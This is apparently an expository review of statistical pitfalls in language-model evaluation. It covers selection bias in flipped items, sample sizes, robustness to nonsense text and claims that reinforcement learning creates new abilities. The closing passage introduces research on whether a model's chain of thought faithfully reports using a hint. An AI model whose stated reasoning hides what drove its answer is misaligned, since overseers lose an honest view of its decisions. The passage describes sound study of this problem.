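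In one example, a researcher tests ten treatments and picks the one with the best result, 3.25. Half of the variation in the treatments' true effects comes from a level they all share. The estimate of the winner's true effect is 0.65 based on its result alone. Taking into account that the other nine did worse lowers the estimate to 0.40, because the others carry information about the shared level. If the treatments' effects and errors are all independent, the two estimates agree. An estimate that uses all ten results needs no correction for selection.

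In a version comparison, the changes across items also share a common level, since an update can raise accuracy everywhere or throughout one subject. A researcher who fits the statistical model to all 2,000 items can therefore safely pick out the largest changes afterwards, if the model describes the data well. Fitting it only to the flipped items leaves out the results that Dawid's argument relies on.

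### Predicting negative flips

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tried to predict which right answers would become wrong after an update (negative flips). They studied five updates within model families, including the same Llama and Qwen updates, with one answer per item at temperature zero. They measured success by the chance that a randomly chosen negative flip gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen item that didn't flip, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

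Among MMLU-Pro items the old model got right, the new model's low confidence in its answer was the best predictor of a negative flip, at 0.82 to 0.85. Across all items, the figure fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. This drop is a selection gap. When the old answer is known to be right, predicting a negative flip only means predicting that the new answer is wrong. In the full set, the items that didn't flip include many that both models got wrong, and the new model is often unsure of those too.

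Low confidence by the old model also predicted negative flips on MMLU-Pro, at 0.74 to 0.84, as expected if near-ties flip most. On HumanEval, a set of only 164 programming problems with 10 to 17 negative flips per update, low confidence predicted flips little better than chance, at 0.44 to 0.64.

Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. This repairs some negative flips but loses some positive ones. Only one of the three cases they describe in detail showed a clear net gain, which was 1.8 points (three problems) on HumanEval. They acknowledge that they chose the risk signal after seeing the results, so even this gain needs confirming on new data.

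### How many answers per item

Cacioli recommends at least three answers per item, because three give a reliability of about 0.90. But reliability mainly measures how well the scores separate easy items from hard ones, which is simple when the model gets most items right almost always or almost never. If both versions have a 50% chance of answering an item correctly, their scores on it will still differ 69% of the time with three answers each.

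The number needed depends on what the researcher wants to know. Finding a change from $p$ to $q$ on a particular item, with an 80% chance of success and the usual 5% threshold, takes about

$$n=\frac{2.80^2\,[p(1-p)+q(1-q)]}{(p-q)^2}$$

answers per version. Testing 2,000 items while keeping the chance of even one false alarm at 5% means replacing 2.80 with 5.06.

| Change in correctness probability | Answers per version, one item | Answers per version, each of 2,000 items |
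|---|---|---|
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 390 | 1,270 |
| 0.40 to 0.60 | 94 | 310 |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 12 | 38 |

Ten answers per item are therefore enough to detect most large shifts but far too few to detect most moderate ones. Even with the 50 answers per item that Xu and Wu collected, a test would miss nearly half of the shifts from 0.4 to 0.6, and correcting for testing many items would make it miss more.

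Recent studies that reran models many times suggest that fewer runs are needed, but they mostly concern averages. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that 9 runs per agent give an 80% chance of detecting a 2% improvement in an agent's overall score, and 15 runs give a 95% chance. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) uses 30 runs and finds that at least 9 are needed to show that scores vary too much between runs to reveal a 5% difference. *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026) asked AI judges each question 50 times and found that combining more than about 20 verdicts added little.

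Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran agents 64 times per question to see how many runs it takes for the intraclass correlation to settle. It settled after 8 to 16 runs on the easier levels of GAIA and about 32 on the hardest. On the hardest level, GPT-4o's intraclass correlation fell from 0.43 with two runs to 0.30 with 64. They attribute this to regression to the mean, but much of the fall comes from their formula, which treats the noise in each question's average as a real difference between questions. Subtracting that noise would remove most of the bias, so fewer runs might be enough.

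Mustahsan and colleagues show that, for a fixed number of answers, asking more questions measures a model's overall accuracy more precisely than repeating the same ones. In their example, asking 100 questions four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than asking 10 questions 40 times each. Repeats become worthwhile once there are no more questions to add. Estimating how much a model has changed overall takes as few as two answers per question from each version, which is enough to measure each version's noise floor and subtract it from the churn. Identifying which questions changed takes dozens or hundreds of answers per question.

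## Questions most harmed by irrelevant text

Changing only the prompt can change a model's answers. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) placed long stretches of nonsense before benchmark questions. Overall accuracy usually changed very little, but some items became much harder and others easier. The researchers reported how far accuracy fell on the worst-affected 10% of items. Selecting items this way is bound to inflate the reported drop. They estimated the inflation in two ways and got different results.

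The nonsense consists of ten texts of made-up words such as "qzdk" and "cfkywa", each 10,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Eight models, including GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, answered 500 items from each of MMLU-Pro, Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) and SimpleQA (short factual questions), and 190 from GPQA. Each model answered every item 20 times without extra text and 20 times with it, twice after each of the ten texts. The models ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting.

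### Why the measures exceed zero when nothing has changed

Let $\Delta_i$ be a model's accuracy on item $i$ with the nonsense minus its accuracy without it. The researchers' first measure is the average absolute change over all $N$ items,

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N|\Delta_i|.$$

For the other, they sort the items by $\Delta_i$, keep the 10% with the largest falls, and average those falls.

If the nonsense text has no effect on an item that the model gets right half the time, accuracy over 20 answers with the text and 20 without it will still differ by about 12.5 percentage points on average. Chance rises and falls cancel in a plain average of $\Delta_i$, but taking absolute values makes both positive. Sorting has a similar effect, because the bottom of the list collects items that did well by chance without the text or badly by chance with it.

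Run-to-run noise can account for most of an apparent prompt effect. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that, for GPT-5.5, the effect of swapping the labelled examples in the prompt was 11.4%, compared with 9.1% for run-to-run noise.

On MMLU-Pro, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 2.1 points from 81.2%, and its average absolute change was 6.7 points. This means that drops on some questions lowered its accuracy by about 4.4 points, while gains on others raised it by about 2.3. Noise accounts for roughly one point of each, so the real drops total more than twice the real gains. The effects cancel more fully for GPT-4.1, whose accuracy didn't change even though its average absolute change was 6.5 points, of which noise accounts for 2.2.

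### Two corrections for the worst 10%

On the 50 MMLU-Pro items where GPT-5.4 lost most, its accuracy fell by an average of 36.8 points, or about seven of the 20 answers to each item. Zhang's group first corrected this figure with a *bootstrap*, which resamples existing data. For each item, they drew a fake set of no-context answers and ten fake pairs of "context" answers, all from the real no-context answers, with repeats allowed. They then averaged the loss on the 50 items that fell most in the fake data. The fake context can't have had any effect, so any loss is noise. This loss averaged 10.6 points over 1,000 repetitions, and subtracting it from the original figure leaves 26.2.

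For the split-sample estimate, they randomly divided both the no-context and the context answers in half. They used one half of each to pick the worst 50 items and the other to measure how far those items fell, so that the same lucky no-context answers couldn't both help select an item and inflate its measured loss. They then swapped the halves, repeated the procedure over 200 random splits, and averaged the results. GPT-5.4's loss was 29.0 points.

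| Mean loss among the worst 10%, in points | Observed | Noise floor | After subtraction | Split-sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, MMLU-Pro | 36.8 | 10.6 | 26.2 | 29.0 |
| GPT-5.4, SimpleQA | 22.0 | 14.6 | 7.4 | 10.7 |
| GPT-5.5, Humanity's Last Exam | 16.9 | 12.6 | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| Mistral Large 3, GPQA | 65.3 | 12.1 | 53.2 | 61.7 |

The 36.8 is the drop for the 50 items in the same answers used to choose them. The same procedure would show a drop of 10.6 even if the nonsense text had no effect, and the 26.2 is the excess over that. The 29.0 is the expected drop for the chosen items on fresh answers, when they are chosen using 10 answers with the nonsense text and 10 without.

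Subtraction usually takes off too much. If the nonsense turns 50 items from always right to always wrong and leaves the other 450 noisy but unaffected, the observed and true losses are both 100 points, because the 50 items stand out too clearly for luck to affect their selection. But the noisy items still produce a floor, and subtracting 10.6 would give 89.4. The bootstrap imitates a case with no real effect, which is when luck matters most. In 31 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark, the split-sample figure is higher than the subtracted one. Zhang and colleagues say that the subtraction isn't an unbiased estimate of the effect.

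The split-sample estimate tends to understate the true loss of the 50 items that lost most, because 10 answers a side will not identify those items exactly, and any other set of 50 can't have lost more. Van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, analysed the simplest problem of this type, estimating the highest of several averages from noisy data. He proved that using the same data to choose the highest candidate and measure its average overestimates the true maximum, while splitting the data underestimates it whenever the wrong candidate might be chosen. No method is unbiased in general, and splitting sometimes has the larger error.

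The same reasoning applies to the average of the worst 50. On average, then, the true loss lies between the split-sample estimate (here 29.0) and the raw estimate (36.8). This range leaves out the considerable uncertainty from having only 500 items. The 95% confidence interval for the split-sample estimate runs from 19.9 to 38.1.

The split-sample estimate is safer for judging whether irrelevant text does any harm, because its expected value is zero when the text has no effect. All 32 of its confidence intervals lie above zero, though some only barely. GPT-5.4's 29-point loss is for a selected tenth of the test. Its overall loss is 2.1 points, so the selection gap is about 27 points.

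Fresh answers don't remove every effect of chance, because both halves contain answers to the same ten nonsense texts. The estimate therefore applies only to those ten. Choosing the items with five of the texts and measuring with the other five would show whether the same items are also harmed by new nonsense texts.

The bare prompt is also just one way to word a question. If GPT-5.4 happens to do unusually well with that exact wording, almost any change will tend to lower its score, and the question may land in the worst 10% without being sensitive to irrelevant text in particular. Even 10 tokens of nonsense caused noticeable losses, which would fit this explanation. A reworded prompt with no added text would be a useful null baseline, including for interpretability work on the cause.

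### Do the same items trouble different models?

Changes on individual items hardly correlate between models. The average correlation on MMLU-Pro is 0.00, with a confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.02. But noise also pushes correlations towards zero, an effect called *attenuation*, so the researchers had to show that their measurements were reliable enough to detect a correlation if one existed.

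They used *split-half reliability*, the correlation between the changes measured on two halves of a model's answers. Cacioli calculated a similar reliability for his change index, but from accuracy scores rather than changes in them. Changes are harder to measure because a difference contains the noise of both scores. Kahveci, Bathke and Blechert (2024) write in *Reaction-time task reliability is more accurately computed with permutation-based split-half correlations* that average times in reaction-time experiments are nearly always highly reliable, while differences between them may not be. They also recommend averaging over many random splits, because the result of any single split is arbitrary.

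The Spearman–Brown formula converts the split-half correlation $r$ into a reliability for the full set of answers:

$$\rho=\frac{2r}{1+r}.$$

GPT-5.4's split-half correlation on MMLU-Pro is 0.73, which gives a reliability of 0.84. If two models have reliabilities $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$, then

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_1\rho_2}.$$

On MMLU-Pro, every model's reliability is at least 0.75, so a true correlation of 0.30 would still be measured as 0.22 or more. Noise therefore can't explain an average correlation of zero.

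The case is weaker on other benchmarks. The paper describes their reliabilities as comparable, but for gpt-oss-120b on GPQA the split-half correlation is 0.22, which gives a reliability of 0.36. On Humanity's Last Exam, a true correlation of 0.30 between gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V4-Pro would appear as about 0.12. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026), which measures the effects of components inside language models, treats a split-half correlation below 0.3 as too low for a small correlation to count as evidence of no link. Three of the 32 combinations are below 0.3. The researchers also have separate evidence from smaller models they ran themselves, where they could read the probability of the right option directly, without sampling noise. The correlations between model families were still close to zero.

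A correlation of zero between signed changes could also arise if two models were unstable on the same items, with one gaining and the other losing at random. The overlap between their lists of worst items helps to test this. If both models were affected on the same 100 of the 500 items, in random directions, their lists of the 50 worst items would share about 25. The reported overlap on MMLU-Pro corresponds to about 8 shared items, compared with 5 by chance. Most of the affected items therefore seem to differ between models. The overlap is slightly above chance, perhaps because several models have low confidence on some of the same items.

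For GPT-5.4 only, the researchers also compared nonsense with three other kinds of irrelevant text, such as random web pages. The changes on individual items had an average correlation across texts of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA, which they interpret as a sign that different texts partly affect the same items. But they seem likely to have compared every kind of text with the same 20 no-context answers. If so, whenever those answers happened to be unusually accurate on an item, all four texts would look harmful. GPT-5.4's reliabilities suggest that this shared noise alone would produce a correlation of about 0.08 on MMLU-Pro and 0.19 on SimpleQA, so it could explain most of the SimpleQA correlation but little of the MMLU-Pro one.

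### Uncertain items and the size of the change

Zhang's group tested whether the text has the most effect on items the model was unsure about. They measured GPT-5.4's uncertainty on each item as $s(1-s)$, where $s$ is its accuracy without the text, and compared this with the squared change $\Delta_i^2$ over all 1,690 items. The rank correlation was 0.66 when they used all the answers to calculate both quantities, and 0.21 when they used separate answers for each.

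Most of the first figure could arise without any effect of the text. When an item doesn't change, its measured change over 20 answers a side has an expected square of

$$\frac{s(1-s)}{20}+\frac{s(1-s)}{20}=\frac{s(1-s)}{10},$$

which is exactly a tenth of the uncertainty. The most uncertain items will therefore appear to change most even when none of them do. Using the same answers for both quantities adds to the problem. A few unlucky mistakes on an easy item raise its measured uncertainty and also the gap between its two scores. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* warns of a similar bias when researchers correlate a patient's first reading with a change calculated from that reading.

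Measuring uncertainty on separate answers solves only the second problem, because uncertain items have noisier changes in any sample. So the researchers set aside a third of the no-context answers to measure uncertainty, divided the rest in half, and did the same with the context answers. This gave two independent measurements of each change, $d_1$ and $d_2$, and they used the product $d_1d_2$ in place of the square. Because the errors in $d_1$ and $d_2$ are independent, they average out, and the product averages the square of the true change, $\Delta_i^2$, which is zero for an item that hasn't changed.

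The corrected correlation of 0.21 is too low, because dividing the answers so finely makes each measurement noisy. The researchers estimate that even a perfect link would appear as only about 0.43. The true correlation may therefore be around 0.5, which is lower than the raw figure but still substantial. Uncertainty hardly predicted whether an item would get better or worse. Three other models' ratings of how ambiguous a question was predicted neither the direction nor the size of the change.

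It is less clear whether uncertain items are more sensitive or whether their probabilities simply have more room to change. A shift that takes an item from 50% to 17% would take one at 99.9% only to 99.5%. The researchers offer two arguments against the second explanation. They repeated the analysis in log-odds, a scale on which these two shifts are equal, and again got a correlation of 0.21. They also simulated the same small shift on every item and found correlations between −0.02 and 0.04.

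Neither argument is conclusive. With only six or seven no-context answers and ten context answers in each half, an item that goes from 99.9% to 99.5% will usually show no mistakes, so its measured change is zero on either scale. The simulated shift would move a 50% item by only 5 points, and the square of that is tiny compared with the noise. The shift is so small because it averages rises and falls that mostly cancel. A better simulation would give each item a large random shift in either direction, unrelated to its uncertainty.

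### Which errors the text causes

Zhang's group looked at items on which GPT-5.4's accuracy changed by more than 20 points. For each item, they drew five pairs of answers, each pairing a correct answer from the condition with higher accuracy with a wrong answer from the other. GPT-5.5 then labelled the kind of error. On MMLU-Pro, calculation mistakes made up 61.6% of the errors on items where accuracy fell, compared with 36.8% on items where it rose. Answering the wrong problem was more common on items where accuracy rose (21.1% against 6.3%).

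A cut-off favors items that differ by chance, just as a ranking does. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* explains that geneticists distinguish the two because they choose genetic variants both by rank and by whether they pass a strict threshold. Here an item passes if it differs by at least five answers out of 20. An item whose probability of a correct answer stays at 0.5 passes 15% of the time, compared with about 12% at 0.7 and about 2% at 0.9.

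The number of such items can be roughly estimated from the noise floor. GPT-5.4's floor for the average absolute change on MMLU-Pro is 2.1 points, which is the noise that about 84 coin-toss items in a set of 500 would create. Around 13 of those 84 would pass the cut-off by luck, six or seven in each direction. If the noise is instead spread over more items with probabilities near 0.9, only two or three would pass.

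The published percentages imply that 38 items got worse and about 19 improved, so luck could account for up to a sixth of the declines and up to a third of the improvements. Most of the declines are probably real, but the description of the improvements is much less reliable.

The researchers labelled the same answers they had used to select the items. If an item was selected by chance, its "introduced" errors are mistakes GPT-5.4 makes just as often without the nonsense. Even on an item that really got worse, some of the wrong answers may be ones the model would have given anyway. Labelling new wrong answers to the same items, collected with and without the nonsense, would separate the errors the text causes from the model's usual ones.

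The five pairs from one item also aren't independent. A chi-squared test of the difference in calculation errors gives 15.6 if the pairs are treated as independent, well above the usual threshold of 3.84, but 3.1 if each item is counted once. The two groups also differ in starting accuracy, because accuracy on an item can fall far only if it starts high and rise far only if it starts low. Mistakes on items a model can usually solve may tend to be slips, whatever comes before the question.

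One published example shows that a single pair may reveal little. Asked to compute 22 / 2 + 9, GPT-5.4 first chose the wrong option, 19, both with and without the nonsense text. Without the text, it then worked out the sum and corrected itself to 20, but with the text it explained that 11 + 9 = 19. The pair is labeled as a calculation error introduced by the text, although the model also made that error without the text before correcting it.

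Letting the models work through the problem gives better evidence that calculation matters. When GPT-4.1 was prompted to think step by step, its loss on the worst 10% of MMLU-Pro items, after subtracting the noise floor, fell from 19.7 points to 6.4. With reasoning set to high, GPT-5.4 largely stopped making calculation errors on the affected items, but it still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

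## Problems newly solved after reinforcement learning

Much of the recent progress of language models in mathematics and programming comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem several times, often eight, and a program checks each answer. Training then makes answers like the right ones more likely and answers like the wrong ones less likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the method works only for tasks whose answers can be checked objectively. Because the model learns from its own attempts, researchers disagree about whether it can learn to solve problems it could not solve before, or only becomes more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes.

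They try to separate the two with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is right. For a problem with success rate $p$ (the correctness probability of earlier sections), this is

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k.$$

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) summarises the dispute over whether reinforcement learning lets models solve new problems. Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that trained models do better than their base models on a single try, but that the base models overtake them when both get hundreds of tries. The trained models solved almost nothing that the base models couldn't. Liu and colleagues reported that longer training does let models solve new problems. Both sides rely on problems that went from unsolved to solved, since new abilities should show up there if anywhere. These problems are also flipped examples, selected on $k$ answers instead of one.

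### When every answer is wrong

A problem counts as unsolved if all $k$ answers are wrong, which has probability $(1-p)^k$. Problems that the model can solve, but rarely, often get this label:

| Success rate | All 8 wrong | All 64 wrong | All 256 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 94% | 77% |
| 1% | 92% | 53% | 8% |
| 5% | 66% | 4% | almost never |

How high could the success rate still be after $k$ failures? The usual 95% upper limit is the rate at which $k$ straight failures would happen only 5% of the time. Setting $(1-p)^k=0.05$ gives

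$$p=1-0.05^{1/k}\approx\frac{3}{k},$$

because $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$ and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. The limit is 1.2% after 256 failures and 4.6% after 64. After 8 failures, where the approximation is poor, it is 31%. It also applies only to a problem chosen in advance. If a test contains 100 problems with a 1% success rate, about 8 of them will fail all 256 tries, and those are the ones a researcher will pick out as unsolved.

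Suppose the base model simply answers everything again. The chance that a problem is unsolved the first time and solved the second is

$$(1-p)^k\big[1-(1-p)^k\big]=(1-p)^k-(1-p)^{2k}.$$

If the base model is run twice with $k$ tries per problem, the share of problems that only the second run solves is, on average, pass@$2k$ minus pass@$k$. The base model's pass@$k$ curve therefore gives the null baseline. If doubling the number of tries raises the model's score by 4 points, a rerun without any training would appear to newly solve 4% of the problems. The problems most likely to go from unsolved to solved have success rates near $0.7/k$, or 0.27% for 256 tries, and they do so in a quarter of reruns.

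### How stable are difficulty labels?

Yulin Chen, He He and Chen Zhao (2026) reported that a model barely improves on some hard problems during training, even though it occasionally solves them. They called these problems unlearnable. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) checked this claim in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* by training a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, five times on 1,023 mathematics problems.

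When one fixed copy of the model answered each problem 128 times, 292 problems had success rates of 10% or less. The original method then dropped every problem that earned no reward in at least one of the five training runs, which left 74. Dropping only the problems that earned no reward in any of the five runs left 228. Filtering on a single run left between 145 and 150, depending on the run.

Under the original rule, combining more runs mostly shrinks the list rather than reducing noise. In each run, the model tried a problem about 53 times on average. If a problem's success rate stayed at 5%, it would have a 28% chance of going unrewarded in at least one of five runs, and at 1% the chance would be 99%. Chakma and colleagues found that the model solved 116 of the 218 dropped problems at least once in 128 tries.

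The list of hard problems changed even without retraining. The researchers twice collected 32 answers per problem from the same fixed model and each time listed the problems at or below the threshold. Of the problems on either list, 80% were on both. The overlap was 75% for separately trained models, so sampling alone could account for about four-fifths of the disagreement between training runs.

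To work out how many answers a stable list needs, they estimated how success rates were distributed across the problems. Let $q_N(p)$ be the chance that a problem with success rate $p$ gets the "hard" label from $N$ answers. The expected overlap between two independent lists is then roughly

$$J_N=\frac{\text{average of }q_N(p)^2}{\text{average of }2q_N(p)-q_N(p)^2},$$

where the top is the share of problems on both lists and the bottom the share on at least one.

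| Answers per problem | Predicted overlap |
|---|---|
| 8 | 63% |
| 16 | 73% |
| 40 | about 80% |
| 128 | 88% |
| 242 (extrapolated) | 90% |
| 2,111 (extrapolated) | 95% |

They recorded their predictions for 40 and 64 answers per problem before collecting any. The measured overlaps were 85% and 87%, slightly better than the predicted 81% and 84%. They therefore recommend about 40 answers per problem to reach 80% overlap for this model and test, and advise measuring before acting on the extrapolated figures. They also recommend pooling the answers into one estimate. Pooling 128 answers gave an overlap of 88%, while splitting them into four blocks of 32 and requiring a "hard" label from every block gave 79%.

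The slow learning itself replicated in five new training runs. Average reward on the 156 problems from the original unlearnable list rose by 3.3 points per 100 training steps, about a third of the 11.0-point rise on hard problems listed as learnable. Reward on the easy problems rose by 36.7 points. The lists came from the earlier study and the scores from new runs, so no answer was used both to sort a problem and to measure its improvement. With this design, an untrained model answering repeatedly would show no rise in any group.

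The original study picked its problems partly for how little they improved, so regression to the mean may explain some of their improvement in the new runs. The ratio of a third may also depend on the measure. When Chakma's group tested the 156 problems directly before and after 120 steps, with 256 answers each, accuracy rose by 12 to 13 points, about three times as much as the slopes imply.

The proposed explanation for the slow learning lost some support. A problem's *gradient* is the direction in which training on it would push the model's parameters, and the original study found that gradients were less alike among unlearnable problems than among easy ones. But each gradient was an average over correct answers, and unlearnable problems typically had 8 correct answers while easy ones had 65. Averages over fewer answers are noisier, which makes them look less alike. Using 11 correct answers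 for every problem reduced the ratio of similarity among easy problems to similarity among unlearnable ones from 2.3 to 1.5. Only 28 of the 71 unlearnable problems had enough correct answers for this comparison, and they were the easier ones in that group, so the true ratio for the whole group is uncertain.

### Entry and exit at 256 tries

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that training lets a model solve new problems, but that pass@256 hides these gains because the model loses the ability to solve even more. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs on about 7,500 problems and tested it on three sets of mathematics and science problems it hadn't trained on. The base model failed all 256 tries on 265 of the test problems and solved the other 711 at least once.

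After two epochs, the trained model solved 70 of the 265 problems that the base model had not solved. After 20 epochs it solved 38 of them, but it failed every try on 152 of the 711 that the base model had solved. McNemar's statistic for 152 losses against 38 gains is 68, so the overall decline is too large to attribute to chance.

The gains are harder to judge, because the 265 problems were selected using the same 256 base answers that gave them their starting score of zero. Only the "after" score comes from answers that weren't used in the selection. Chen and colleagues recognise this and test each entry for noise. If a problem's success rate hasn't changed, each right answer is equally likely to come from the base model's tries or the trained model's. The chance that all $c$ right answers come from the trained model is then about $1/2^c$, or 50% for one right answer and 3% for five.

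That test applies to one problem at a time, but the pass@$k$ curves also give a rough estimate of how many entries luck would produce. Raising the tries from 128 to 256 increased the base model's score by 3.4 points on the largest benchmark, OlympiadBench, by 4.3 on MinervaMath and by 10.1 on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. These gains add up to about 38 problems, which is how many a rerun with 128 tries would newly solve. Each doubling had been adding slightly fewer problems on OlympiadBench, so 35 is a reasonable guess for a rerun with 256. The last column below breaks this figure down by the number of right answers, assuming that the success rates of hard problems are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale.

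| Right answers out of 256 when solved | Entries, epoch 2 | Entries, epoch 20 | Losses, epoch 20 | Base-against-base rerun, each direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 70 | 38 | 152 | about 35 |
| At least 2 | 27 | 17 | 91 | about 10 |
| At least 5 | 3 | 3 | 32 | about 0.5 |

The curves seem to use a more lenient scoring rule than the counts, so the last column could be off by a fair amount. Still, luck could explain about half of the entries at epoch 2 and most of those at epoch 20, but only a small part of the losses.

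Some of the newly solved problems almost certainly reflect real improvement. On one problem, the base model got no right answers in 256 attempts and the trained model got at least ten. If each of ten right answers were equally likely to come from either model, all ten would come from the trained model about once in 1,100 times. The trained model had also become worse on many hard problems, so chance alone should give it fewer newly solved problems than a rerun of the base model would. The finding that 134 of the 265 problems were newly solved at one or more of six checkpoints is weaker evidence, because each problem had six chances to be solved by luck. A problem whose success rate stayed at 0.27% would count as newly solved at least once 98% of the time.

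Chen's group blame the losses on overtraining. If a model solves a problem once in eight tries, its success rate is probably high enough that it would almost certainly solve the problem in 256. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256 much, but it does narrow the range of solutions the model produces, which can keep it from finding rare solutions to other problems. Pass@256 can therefore fall even when the model has learned something new.

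They tested this by training only on problems with no right answers in eight tries, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on two difficult tests. This compares scores on whole tests, so selecting problems can't inflate the gain. A refined version, which also gives some weight to problems with up to three right answers, matched or beat the base model on all four tests. But the gains were 0.4 points or less except on AIME, where 10 points equals three problems. Each result comes from a single training run.

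### Sorting problems by the base model's success rate

In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) studied problems of every difficulty, not only the unsolved ones. They grouped mathematics problems by how many of the base model's 256 answers were right and compared each group's success rate before and after training. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, training raised the success rate by 36.6 points on training problems with 65 to 128 right answers and by 24.7 points on those with 17 to 64. The gains were only 0.6 points on problems with 1 to 4 right answers and 0.5 points on problems with none.

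The same base-model answers determined both each problem's group and its "before" score. This hardly matters in the middle groups, because a success rate measured on 256 answers is usually within about 3 points of the true rate. Rerunning the base model would show almost no change in those groups, so their large gains are real. In the group with no right answers, the score cannot fall on a rerun, and a rerun would reproduce some of the 0.5-point gain.

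Kim and colleagues conclude that training improves performance on the easier problems while worsening it on the hardest. Their evidence is that 3 of the 18 test problems with 1 to 4 right answers before training had none afterwards. But a problem with one right answer in 256 has roughly a 25% to 50% chance of getting none on a rerun, depending on how success rates are distributed. Two to six of the 18 should therefore drop to zero even if training changed nothing. The 32 problems that Chen's group saw fall from five or more right answers to none are much better evidence of real losses.

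Kim's group offers a plausible mechanism. In the common training method they used, a problem has no effect on the model when all eight attempts at it are wrong. This happens 85% of the time for a problem with a 2% success rate, so easier problems determine most of the changes to the model.

Qin, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, used a similar design with 64 answers per problem and five random seeds. Accuracy rose most on problems of medium difficulty, by up to 45 points on training problems and about 35 on test problems. The trained model solved two previously unsolved training problems and no new test problems. The researchers call this limit a "coverage wall". They sorted problems by the base model's accuracy and plotted the change from that same accuracy, and they don't mention using a separate set of answers for the sorting. Regression to the mean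 would therefore raise the apparent gains on the hardest problems and lower them on the easiest, but this effect is far too small to produce a 45-point peak.

If a base model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each try, two runs of 64 tries would differ half the time in whether they solve it. Qin and colleagues also found that the number of solved problems keeps rising with more tries, so rerunning the base model should solve a few problems that the first run missed. If "unsolved" refers to a single set of 64 tries, then finding no newly solved test problems after training is slightly worse than expected if training had no effect. If it refers to all five sets together, a rerun would solve fewer new problems, and the result is less surprising.

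### Reliability or new ability

Yang comes closest to running the missing baseline. He compared 20 trained models with their base models, using eight answers per problem, and counted the problems that only one model in each pair solved. On physics problems, the trained models solved 128 that their base models failed in all eight tries, while the base models solved 153 that the trained models failed. He then gave both models in 18 of the pairs 24 more tries. The trained models solved 23% of the problems their base models had failed, and the base models solved 27% of the problems the trained models had failed.

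Yang also examined 144 of the problems that only the trained model had solved. The largest batch contained 121 of them. The base model solved 87 of these when given 56 more tries, and another 22 were no longer solved only by the trained model when both models answered again. In 9 more, the answers differed only in form. That left 3 problems from this batch and 2 from a smaller one, so 5 of the 144 (3.5%) held up as new physics.

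Yang subtracts the problems that only the base model solved from those that only the trained model solved, and finds a net gain of at most 2.1 points on any test. The subtraction removes the effect of luck, but it also lets real losses cancel real gains. Harmon and colleagues raised the same objection to average scores in the study of forgetting. The base models in Yang's comparison had also already learned to reason at length, so reinforcement learning may have had less to add.

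Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, give more evidence that the base model already has much of the ability. On 120 competition problems, training raised single-try accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered about a third of the gain. They then let the base model write each solution, but inserted the trained model's top token wherever the two models' top choices differed. The inserted tokens made up about 4% of the total and recovered 90.5% of the gain.

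A base model can get the right answer without solving the problem. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) gave a model 192 tries at each of 50 hard problems before training, with its extended reasoning switched off. The model got the right answer at least once on 48% of the problems, but its reasoning was valid at least once on only 16%. Counting lucky answers as solutions makes the base model look more capable than it is, so fewer problems count as newly solved after training.

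Kim's group was sceptical that reinforcement learning lets a model solve new problems, but found that it improves the quality of solutions. Training the base model further on its own correct answers raised its test accuracy by 0.8 points, while training it on the reinforcement-learned model's answers raised it by 11.6 points. This comparison uses the whole test set, so it doesn't depend on which problems flipped.

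*AuXSpec* (2026) reports the clearest expansion in what a model can solve, on a task where models write formal descriptions of what a program should do. Within 256 tries, the model trained with reinforcement learning solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and the starting model solved 1 that the trained model did not. If we ran the starting model twice, each run would account for about half of the problems that only one run solved, and a split of 33 to 1 or better in the trained model's favour would occur by chance about twice in a billion times. The trained model also solved more problems in 8 tries than the starting model did in 256. The gap between them was still narrowing, from 13.0 points at 128 tries to 10.6 at 256, so the starting model might solve some of the 33 with more tries.

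Part of the disagreement is about what "can solve" means. As Kim and colleagues point out, a language model gives every possible answer some probability, so in principle it could eventually solve anything. If training raises a problem's success rate from 0.5% to 60%, the base model has about a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries, so pass@256 will usually show no new ability. With only a few tries, though, the trained model can do something the base model practically can't.

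Whether reinforcement learning makes new problems solvable may also depend on the task and the training data. Qin's group built an artificial navigation task in which a model had to plan and carry out a sequence of moves. Reinforcement learning expanded the set of solvable problems only slightly at first. It helped more when they removed misleading cues from the data or reduced the number of possible moves, and much more when they quadrupled the number of training problems.

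## Answers changed by hints and the faithfulness of stated reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It helps people oversee a model only if it is *faithful*, meaning that it includes what led to the answer. Researchers often test this by asking a question, asking it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, and keeping the cases in which the model switches to that answer. Then they check whether the model wrote that it used the hint. If it didn't, they count the reasoning as unfaithful.

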